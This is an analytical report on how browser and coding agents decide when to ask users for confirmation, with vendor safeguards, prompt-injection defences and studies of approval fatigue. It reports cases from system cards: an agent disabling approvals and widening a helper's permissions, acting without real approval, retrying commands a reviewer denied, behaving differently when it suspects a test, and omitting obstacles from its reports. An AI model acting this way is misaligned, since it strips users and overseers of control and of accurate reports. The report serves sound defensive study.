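Chrome checks each address against a fixed list of sensitive sites. According to Google, Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sites, such as those that deal with banking transactions or personal medical information. Text on a page can't override this check, but the list may leave out sensitive sites, such as a village clinic's site or a general online shop that holds years of a customer's pharmacy orders.

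Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes an experimental agent in Edge that combined a site list with detection of sensitive contexts. In the default Balanced mode, the agent could use sites on a curated list and had to ask the user before using any other. In Strict mode, it had to ask about every site, including those on the list. In both modes, it also stopped when it detected a sensitive context, such as email, banking or health. This detection might catch a site that a list omits, like a village clinic's, but it can also miss a page that a list would have caught.

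Edge also checked whether a site was relevant to the task. In Microsoft's example, the agent pauses because Wikipedia "might not be related to this action" and asks the user whether to continue or cancel. Visiting Wikipedia is usually harmless, which suggests that relevance checks can easily produce unnecessary questions.

Identifying a site as sensitive helps only if the product acts on that information. The browser inside Anthropic's desktop app can copy the user's signed-in sessions from another browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, the import at first left out banking, email and single sign-on sites (those whose login opens other accounts) unless the user chose to include them. The current version labels those sites and lists them first, but selects every site by default. A user who accepts the default selection now gives Claude a signed-in session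 at the bank. The import happens before any task begins, so the confirmations that govern Claude's own actions don't apply to it.

### Supervision on email and banking sites

Operator's watch mode paused the agent on email sites when the user stopped watching, which went further than asking for permission once at the start. Atlas later had a similar rule for some financial sites.

Supervision suits a long series of small steps, such as sorting forty emails into folders. Asking the user to confirm each move would be excessive, but strangers wrote most of the text the agent is reading, and any message might contain an instruction to the agent. A user who is watching can stop the agent after two or three messages go into the wrong folder and move them back.

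Having the user watch the agent is a poor safeguard for actions that happen instantly. An agent can press "Send" faster than anyone can react, so sending needs its own confirmation even when the user is watching. The browser can also detect attention only roughly, by checking whether the tab is in front and whether the mouse has moved recently, and the user may be looking at a phone the whole time.

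The other drawback is that the user can't do anything else, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. Newer products tend to work in the background. Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, an agent for workplaces, uses a hidden Edge tab while the user follows its progress in a chat. Microsoft says the tab appears only when the user has to take over, for example to enter a code or unlock an account.

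OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to letting Codex operate desktop apps, only advises users to stay present for payment, credential and security settings, whereas watch mode stopped the agent when the user was not paying attention. OpenAI's guidance for developers does not include a supervision level.

### Claude in Chrome's three modes

The user of Claude in Chrome chooses how often it stops. The current guide, in a copy from November 2026, describes three permission modes:

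- **Manually approve.** In the older side panel, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it, asking before it uses another site or takes a sensitive action. In the newer panel there is no plan, and Claude asks before each action.
- **Automatically approve.** Claude works without routine questions while a safety check reviews each action. This is the default in the newer panel.
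- **Skip all approvals.** Claude doesn't pause to ask, and no automatic check reviews what it does.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the automatic mode uses a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and unsafe. The classifier compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step.

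The guide's account of the skip mode conflicts with its list of actions that need explicit permission in every mode. Besides authorisations, that list includes changing permission settings, entering potentially sensitive information and deleting anything permanently. A user who skips approvals and asks Claude to tidy a mailbox therefore can't be sure whether it will ask before permanently deleting emails.

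One way to reconcile these statements is to assume that Anthropic has trained Claude to ask about those four kinds of action, and that "nothing checks" refers only to the separate classifier. The statement that Claude doesn't pause would then be wrong in four important cases. Alternatively, the request itself may count as explicit permission, so "Empty my trash" would permit the deletion but an instruction hidden in an email would not. With the classifier off, only the model's judgement would distinguish the user's request from the hidden instruction. On either reading, the user depends on the same model that has just read the email to catch a harmful action.

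In August 2026, Anthropic still prohibited permanent deletion. By November it had moved deletion to the list of actions that need permission and removed it from a second passage about what Claude cannot do, so the change was probably deliberate. Users of the skip mode, who in August could count on a ban on emptying the trash, now have to rely on Claude asking first, in a mode that Anthropic describes as not asking questions. The bans on purchases, creating accounts and downloads from untrusted sources remain.

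Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has three similar levels, called manual, assisted and allow all. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* also describes an optional sandbox that works independently of these levels. If the programmer turns it on, it restricts the files and network that terminal commands can reach, even when the agent doesn't ask for approval. A browser agent working in somebody's signed-in accounts has no close equivalent, because a sandbox can protect the computer but not the emails on the mail provider's servers.

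### How far one approval reaches

The mode determines how often the user is asked for approval, and the user chooses how much each approval covers. When Claude in Chrome asks about a site, the user can allow a single action or always allow actions there. The second choice lasts until the user revokes it in the extension's settings, which also show a history of permissions.

Anthropic's agent should still ask before permanently deleting anything on an always-allowed site, because permanent deletion is on the list of actions that need confirmation in every mode. But the listed exceptions for always-allowed sites cover only downloads, sensitive information and authorisations, so a user who reads only the part about sites could easily conclude that the agent will delete without asking.

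When Codex operates a Mac, it asks the user to approve each app. The user can choose "Always allow" for a calculator or for Chrome, but allowing Chrome gives Codex far more access, including to every account the user is signed in to. OpenAI says Codex may still ask before sensitive actions, and suggests saving approvals only for apps the user trusts Codex to operate automatically.

Approval controls have to be out of the agent's reach, but an agent could run agent-browser's approval command itself. Codex can't operate terminal apps or its own window, because doing so could bypass its security policies, and it can't approve the computer's security prompts. Microsoft kept its Edge agent away from the browser's settings pages and blocked it from giving sites access to the camera.

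### What an administrator controls

An employer can overrule many of an employee's choices. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* describes an allowlist of sites that Claude may open and a blocklist of sites that it may never open, whatever the employee permits. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it later. Like Chrome's restriction to relevant sites, these lists limit which sites Claude can visit but don't control what it does on them.

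Vendors set opposite defaults for browser agents. Claude in Chrome is on for business customers unless an administrator turns it off, except in organisations set up for HIPAA, the American law on health records. In those organisations, an owner has to turn it on and then either name the sites it may open or change the default site policy. Microsoft leaves browser use in Copilot Cowork off until an administrator enables it. The organisation's existing web filters and rules against data leaving the company then apply to the agent. Employees still see an approval card before the agent submits personal data or makes a change.

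Administrators can also remove a permission mode. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes one setting that hides automatic approval and another that stops new tasks from starting in that mode. An administrator who hides automatic approval should check whether the skip mode is still available, because an employee tired of approving each step might switch to it, and it lacks automatic approval's safety check.

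Connectors link Claude to services such as a company's customer database. Several layers of permissions can apply to a connector at once, and if they conflict, Anthropic applies the most restrictive one. By default, employees must give fresh approval in each task for tools that can change data, and a role with wider permissions can't override this. Tools that only read data are exempt if the connector labels them as read-only. Most custom connectors have no such labels, so Claude asks about all of their tools. This produces needless questions, but treating unlabelled tools as read-only would let them delete records without approval.

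Tightening a rule doesn't necessarily undo what happened under the old one. An administrator can stop employees from copying their signed-in sessions into Claude's browser, but Anthropic says sessions already copied stay there until they expire or the employee clears them.

### Why a web page can't grant permission

OpenAI tells developers that text in a page, document or tool result can neither grant permission nor override the user's instructions. A supplier may write "The account holder has approved this transfer" on a page in good faith, but permission still has to come from somebody with authority over the account.

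The rule needs stating because a language model receives the user's request, the company's policy and a stranger's product review as text in the same context, and it has to keep track of who wrote what. OpenAI treats what the user types as the user's intention, even when it is risky, but treats anything the user pastes or uploads as someone else's text.

A user might tell an agent to "do what my landlord's email says", and the email might ask for a meter reading and a copy of the user's passport. This case is awkward because the user did authorise something but may not have known that the email mentioned a passport. A sensible agent would use the email to find out what the landlord wants, send the reading if the user has made clear that it may, and ask the user about the passport.

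Page text can still give the agent a reason to be more careful. If a page warns that a deletion is permanent, the agent should take the warning seriously, since a false warning leads only to one unnecessary question. Attackers could fill pages with alarming warnings until the user stops reading the questions, but that is slower and less certain to work than if page text could authorize the agent to act without asking.

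### Rules derived from the task

A rule written for one task can be much stricter than a fixed rule about passwords or deletions, which has to work for every task. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the model has to create a visitor badge for someone named Mira. The application's confirmation code lets the model type only "Mira", only in the name box, and click only the button that creates the badge. If the model tried to enter another name because of a hidden instruction, the code would block it.

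A programmer wrote that rule by hand. A consumer's agent would need a new rule for every request, and researchers have tried to generate them. One approach borrows from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Under this theory, whether a flow is proper depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is passed on. A customer's phone number may go to an electricity supplier so that the supplier can call about an outage, but it shouldn't go to a survey site that the agent came across on the way.

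*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) applies the theory by dividing the work between two models. The first has access to the task and all the user's data, and selects only the data the task requires. The second communicates with the outside party and receives none of the user's other data. In the paper's tests, an ordinary agent protected private data in 94 per cent of cases, but in only 45 per cent after a single message that misrepresented the situation. The divided agent protected it in 97 per cent of cases under the same attack, because the data was selected before the misleading message arrived and the model that read the message had no access to the rest.

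Other systems restrict what the agent can do. In *Progent* (2025), a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools and limits on how the agent may use them, and ordinary code enforces the list. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a trusted model writes the task as a short program before any outside text arrives. Later text can supply values to the program, such as an amount or a date, but can't add steps to it. The paper's system, CaMeL, completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard benchmark with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. These tests used models that are now old, so the design matters more than the scores.

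Google names CaMeL as a partial inspiration for the model that checks actions in Chrome. Chrome's rule limiting the agent to relevant sites is also based on the task. A gating function that never receives untrusted web content selects these sites, and the planning model can't add a site without the function's approval. Chrome also hides embedded parts of a page that come from unrelated sites.

Rules based on the user's request are only as precise as the request. "Download November's bill from BrightGrid" implies one site and one file, while "sort out my electricity" could justify almost anything the supplier's website allows. These rules also work poorly when the agent has to learn the steps as it goes, for example when a user who is moving house asks it to follow whatever procedure the supplier sets out. The agent then needs a looser rule or has to ask the user more questions.

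### One download in three contexts

The layers can produce three different outcomes for the same PDF, even within Claude in Chrome.

| Context | Rule that decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| At home, on the supplier's site, which the user always allows, in manual mode | Downloads are an exception to "always allow" | Claude asks before saving the bill |
| At home, attached to an email from an unknown sender | Ban on downloads from untrusted sources | Claude should refuse, if it judges the source untrusted |
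| At work, where the supplier isn't on the employer's allowlist | Administrator's site list | Claude never reaches the bill |

The first outcome depends on the user's settings. In the skip mode, the user probably wouldn't see the question. In the automatic mode, the classifier would compare the download with the request and should allow a bill that the user asked for. It is unclear from Anthropic's guide whether Claude would also ask.

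At work, the employer's rule applies to Claude but not to the employee. Anthropic says that if the employee types the supplier's web address into Claude's built-in browser, the page opens with a banner about the organisation's policy and with Claude's tools switched off. The employee can then look for the bill by hand.

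## How a running agent recognises that it must ask

A confirmation rule works only if part of the system identifies the sensitive action before it happens. On BrightGrid's contact page, the click that saves a new phone number looks much like the click that opens a help menu. Developers usually combine three mechanisms to tell such clicks apart.

| Mechanism | Information available to it | How it misses a sensitive action |
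|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule in the surrounding software | The web address, the type of command, sometimes a button's label | The action isn't on the list, or looks like a harmless one |
| Trained judgement of the model doing the task | The user's request, the page and the earlier steps | Text on the page misleads the model, or the model misunderstands what it is doing |
| Second model that reviews proposed actions | Usually the proposed action and the user's goal | It lacks context, or makes the same mistake as the first model |

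### Fixed rules

The software around the model can apply a rule only to the information it receives. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes the model's output as a function call for its proposed next action. For a click, that call may contain little more than a position on the screen.

Fixed rules therefore work best for things the browser does itself, such as opening an address or filling in a saved password. Chrome can reliably ask before a sign-in with a saved password because it holds the passwords. Fixed rules work less well for buttons inside a web page. Code can read a button's label, but "Continue" may open another form on one site and place an order on another.

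In its October 2025 preview, Microsoft turned off downloads and stopped Edge's agent from using saved form data, including passwords. The agent therefore didn't have to recognise when to ask before these actions, but it also couldn't complete tasks that required them, such as fetching an electricity bill.

An agent may switch off a fixed rule that requires confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which the user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Without asking, Astra allowed the helper to take every available action in its chat, source-control and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it to run. OpenAI's monitor flagged behaviour this serious in only 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks, but a single change of this kind removes every later request for approval.

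### The model's own judgement

The model doing the task has the most context. It can use the user's request and the earlier steps to infer that a particular "Continue" button will place an order.

Developers use examples to teach agents when to ask for confirmation. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a model based on o3, it trained the model on extra data about when to ask and when to refuse. GPT-5.5 also receives a written confirmation policy in the system message, the instructions that come before the user's request.

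Judgement is less dependable than code, and Parker's wording reflects this. Chrome's agent "will require" confirmation before it opens a site on the sensitive list, but it "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message.

An injected instruction can make the model act without requesting confirmation, as Anthropic's mailbox test showed. This can also happen without an attacker, for example if the model mistakes a button that sends an email for one that saves a draft.

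Even a model that asks for permission may act before the user answers. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some of those cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated. These were difficult hacking exercises, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen during household errands. Still, because a model may go ahead without approval, the application should hold the action until a real approval arrives instead of relying on the model to wait.

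### A second model

In Chrome, a planning model reads the page and proposes actions, and the User Alignment Critic checks each one using only metadata about it. Google built both models with Gemini. When the Critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries another plan. After repeated vetoes, the planning model can return control to the user.

The Critic therefore mainly blocks actions, and the user may never learn that it intervened. If an agent is fetching a bill, the Critic should stop it from opening an unrelated survey. It is less likely to detect a wrong digit when the user has asked the agent to change a phone number, because the action matches the request. Hidden text on a page can also lead the planning model to propose a harmful action that seems to fit the task. Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context than the planning model, but argues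 that its job is also simpler, since it only approves or rejects actions.

Edge's relevance check, which also relies on a second model, asks the user sooner whether to continue. Microsoft's Wikipedia example involves a site unrelated to the task, so a check like this could miss a harmful change on the right site, such as new bank details on BrightGrid's own page. Microsoft was also testing Task Tracker, which monitors the model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from its task after reading outside text. This could reveal a hijacked agent before it proposes anything odd, but in October 2025 Microsoft was still trying to reduce false alarms.

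When OpenAI opened its computer-use model to developers in March 2025, the model's reply could include "pending safety checks" along with the next action. Separate checks warned of malicious instructions in the screenshot, a site unrelated to the task, and a sensitive site. To continue, the application had to send back an acknowledgement. OpenAI told developers to consult the user first, but left that step to the application. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could write code to return the acknowledgement automatically, and OpenAI would receive the same message as if a person had read the warning.

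Codex has a reviewer called Auto-review, a second model that examines certain commands before they run outside the agent's restricted area. It blocks commands it judges unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything substantively similar. In OpenAI's tests of what agents do after such a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get around it in 5 per cent of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Retrying is a problem because any reviewer misses some unsafe commands, and each new attempt is another chance for one to get through.

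OpenAI also tested the reviewer itself for "dots", the always-on agents it launched in September 2026. It edited records of its employees' agents so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the words that gave the user's permission, and made 30 such cases in each of six categories. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. With only 30 cases, one error changes a category's score by more than three percentage points, so small differences between categories mean little.

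A second model helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose the agent asks in 94 per cent of the cases where it should, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the rest. Then 0.6 per cent of the sensitive actions would go ahead without a question or a block. The real figure will be higher if both models tend to miss the same actions. This is a particular risk when the models come from the same family, as they do in Chrome.

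### How often OpenAI's models ask

Recall is the share of cases requiring confirmation where the agent asks for it. In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and reported an average recall of 92 per cent. It repeated the test on the o3 version in May and later published similar scores for its general models.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | Average or general score |
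|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Not separate | Not separate | 92% |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 100% | Not separate | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The two Operator rows come from one test. The improvement between them is about 12 of the 607 tasks, so some of it could be luck. The four GPT-5 rows come from one comparison in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5. Those scores are out of 1 and are not labelled recall, but they appear to measure much the same thing. Because the Operator test and the later one may differ, the matching 94s don't prove that the models made no progress in a year.

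The scores for payments are close to perfect, probably because a checkout page is easy to recognise. The general score covers more varied actions, and people might disagree about whether an agent should ask before taking some of them.

### What a recall score leaves out

The confirmation results in these cards don't show how many of the agent's questions were unnecessary. This matters because an agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall but be almost useless. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 need confirmation. At 94 per cent recall, it asks about 47 of them. If it also asks about 5 per cent of the other 950 actions, it adds about 48 unnecessary questions, which is about half of all the questions the user has to read.

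OpenAI has measured both kinds of error elsewhere. Its o3 Operator card reports that the new model refused every illicit task in one test, and that needless refusals fell from 30 to 13 per cent. For Auto-review, OpenAI replayed 5,000 unedited employee requests to measure how often the reviewer would deny ordinary work. Measuring both kinds of error for confirmations would make those scores much more informative.

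GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. To avoid needless pauses, OpenAI suggests that developers tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and continue, but to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

There are also no separate published scores for passwords or downloads, which presumably fall under the general score if the test includes them at all. An average can hide a serious weakness. If each category had equal weight, Operator's 92 per cent could have come from nineteen categories at 96 per cent and one at 16. A user therefore can't learn from the average whether the agent will ask before saving a file.

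A recall test may also count a bad question as a success. Operator's question about the survey email would pass, even though it repeated the email's false story. A well-timed question is only useful if it gives the user a fair chance to spot the problem.

### Several questions in one errand

A score of 94 per cent for each question means a lower chance of getting through a whole errand without a miss. Suppose the rules require confirmation at five points in an extended version of the electricity errand: entering the password, entering the one-time code, saving the bill, changing the phone number and emailing the bill to a flatmate. If r is the recall at each point, n is the number of points and the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is

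1 − rⁿ = 1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27.

The agent would skip at least one required question in about 27 per cent of such errands. At Operator's original rate of 92 per cent, it would do so in 34 per cent.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because one cause can affect several steps. A malicious page might persuade the agent to stop asking for the rest of the task, or the agent might take the user's first approval to cover everything that follows. At one extreme, the agent asks all five questions in 94 per cent of errands and none in the other 6 per cent. The chance of at least one miss is 6 per cent, but each failure leaves the user with no protection. At the other extreme, no errand contains more than one miss, and the chance of a miss is 30 per cent. The average number of missed questions is 0.3 per errand in every case.

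Recall may also fall as a session gets longer. OpenAI gave its dots agent a series of related tasks in which the limits of its authority often changed without the user saying so. The agent went moderately beyond its authority in 8.6 per cent of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent when there were ten. If each task carried the same independent risk, the expected rate for the longer series would be about 14 per cent. The higher observed rate could be chance, but it fits the idea that old permissions become harder to keep apart as they accumulate. OpenAI found no severe breaches in either series.

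### The claim of a 90 per cent reduction

OpenAI did not show how it arrived at the 90 per cent reduction in risk that it claimed for Operator's confirmations. If the agent asks about a share r of the errors, and the user catches a share q of those, confirmations prevent r × q of them. With r at 92 per cent, the result depends heavily on the user:

| Share of errors the user catches when asked | Reduction in errors |
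|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 50% | 46% |

The 98 per cent needed for OpenAI's figure could be lower if Operator asked about its own errors more often than about the test tasks, or higher if it asked about them less often. For example, if the model didn't treat setting the medication reminder as a sensitive action, even a careful user would not have been asked about the wrong date.

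The number of errors was also small, so the figure of "approximately 90 per cent" could depend on a single task. If OpenAI reran the 100 prompts that had produced 13 errors, one remaining error would mean a reduction of 92 per cent, and two a reduction of 85 per cent.

The card for GPT-6 Astra provides better evidence, because it compares bad outcomes with and without the written confirmation policy. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and sales software, and gave them deliberately ambiguous instructions.

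| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes by 57 per cent overall and its unauthorised transactions by 81 per cent. It did much less to prevent data leaks, perhaps because a payment has an obvious final step, whereas a leak can happen while the agent is filling in an ordinary form. Astra caused far fewer unintended outcomes even without the policy, which barely changed its overall rate.

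These figures measure what the written policy adds to a model that OpenAI had already trained to be careful. They leave out any benefit from confirmations that the training produces by itself, so they don't directly test the 90 per cent claim. The models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In OpenAI's separate simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

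OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Such omissions make a missed confirmation harder to discover, because a user who was never asked may have only the agent's report to rely on.

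## How people respond to repeated prompts

Even when an agent asks at the right moment, the user has to notice that something is wrong and refuse. Most of the evidence on how people handle repeated requests comes from programmers, because coding agents ask much more often than browser agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic says this left developers making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

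### Approvals in Claude Code

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands between the two posts, or the users who refused most often may have changed their settings or left, so the rise doesn't show that people became less careful.

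Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. It may also mean that plans give people more to disagree with. A safe plan can still rewrite a file that the programmer wanted to keep, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to reject a command that lists the contents of a folder.

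Many users no longer see some of the requests. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a permission request. Of these rules, 5 per cent allow any command, and another 43 per cent allow anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips all permission requests.

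People seem to approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, as reported by The Decoder, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

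That is plausible, though the numbers would look similar if some people had got tired of clicking. Anthropic cautions, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the rise may come from users setting up the product the way they like it. People who dislike working with an agent also rarely reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group probably contains more people who trusted Claude from the start.

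A programmer who approves everything may still check the work in other ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers did little monitoring while the agent worked, but revised its plans beforehand and reviewed its output afterwards. Reviewing afterwards works less well for a browser agent than for code. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a user can't recall an email or stop a payment that has gone through.

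### What programmers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so the real share of careful readers is probably lower.

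In the survey, about 77 per cent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator rights. One interviewee preferred to approve requests in bulk because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Approving routine requests without much thought matters little if programmers really do slow down for dangerous ones, but they can only do so when a request looks dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like an ordinary installation step but can run any code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the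 request gave the user too little information, so at least six involved both. People who had no trouble had nothing to report, so these counts don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

### What an approval rate leaves open

An approval rate mixes good requests with bad ones. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, a the chance that the user approves a good one, and q the chance that the user rejects a bad one. Then

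approval rate = (1 − b) × a + b × (1 − q).

Suppose 2 per cent of requests are bad. A careful user who rejects 90 per cent of the bad requests and about 1 per cent of the good ones approves 97 per cent of all requests. A careless user who rejects only 10 per cent of the bad requests and about 3 per cent of the good ones also approves 97 per cent, so the company's log would show the same approval rate for both.

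To tell them apart, somebody has to know which requests were bad. The simplest way is to plant some.

### Tests with planted mistakes

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, though it would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the request.

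About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the command. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth request, part of the drop reflects which testers got that far.

The early figure is at least as worrying as the fall, because 83 per cent of testers approved the command before the session could have worn them down. Some may not have understood it. Others may have been used to approving requests in their ordinary jobs, or cared little about a computer that wasn't theirs. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The test is still the largest direct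 measurement of how people respond to a bad request from an agent.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used tasks much closer to a household's. The 113 participants, who lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and calendar work, a trip to the airport and leftover jobs in the evening. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

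Yan had 34 of the participants approve every action. They refused 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds over each decision. One of the seven unrequested actions, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, may not have been a mistake, since many travellers would appreciate it, and 30 of the 34 allowed it. Excluding that call, the participants refused 68 per cent of the unrequested actions. They most often refused a public post saying that the user was travelling, which only seven people allowed.

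These participants were far better at refusing than Anthropic's testers, yet a log of their answers would look just as unremarkable. If only 1 per cent of the agent's actions had been unrequested, and the participants had responded to each kind of action as they did in the test, they would have approved about 94 per cent of all actions, roughly the figure Anthropic first published for Claude Code.

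People's decisions also differed from what they had said beforehand. Another group in Yan's study set general rules before the day began and mostly chose to have the agent ask. When the agent asked, they approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said it should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or being asked may have made the actions seem normal.

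In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people review an agent's finished work. The 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the supplied checks exposed, and in two it had a defect that passed the checks. The researchers had results for 71 of the defects that passed the checks, and participants found and fixed 28 of them. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect.

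A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an exposed one, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Results also improved from 28 to 51 per cent between the first and second halves of the session, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Users of a browser agent rarely get such feedback, because they learn of a mistaken approval only if it causes trouble.

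| Study | Who had to notice | What was wrong | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry, approving every action | An action the user hadn't requested | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python, reviewing code | A defect that passed the checks | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers, approving commands | One dangerous command | 1 request per session | 13.6% |

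People caught a smaller share of mistakes in the studies where mistakes were rarer. This could be a coincidence, since the studies differ in many other ways, but it is plausible because people who have just found problems expect more. Bad requests are probably even rarer in everyday use. None of the three studies let an attacker influence the request, as a malicious web page can when the agent repeats the page's claims to the user. That would presumably make bad requests harder to detect.

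### Supervising a browser agent

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with hostile pages. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked for an unwanted subscription. The researchers built 16 tasks around these designs and compared people working alone with people supervising a browser agent, who could stop it and take over at any time.

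In 14 of the 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised the agent. Often this was because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They could therefore avoid a trick without recognising it. They noticed fewer tricks when supervising, reporting no manipulation in 66 per cent of their answers, compared with 59 per cent when people worked alone.

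Several participants looked at nothing on the page except the product the agent had picked. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons. One assumed it had chosen the cheapest item but could not tell from the screen.

When the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action first. This is the most encouraging result for browser agents and contrasts sharply with the behaviour of Anthropic's testers. But participants answered only a few requests during a short laboratory visit, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often people refused a bad one. The page might also have influenced the agent's choice of product before the agent asked for confirmation, in which case a user who carefully checked the price and address would still confirm the wrong product.

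Other studies of supervision have been small or short. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company each spent an hour with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a browser. The researchers recorded whether the person and the agent together completed the task correctly, which doesn't separate the person's vigilance from the agent's competence. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared ways of timing confirmations by giving 48 people from a university seven trials each, only one of which was free of errors. Somebody who sees a mistake in most trials has little chance to become complacent, so the study can't show what happens after a hundred uneventful requests.

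### Browser warnings and app permissions

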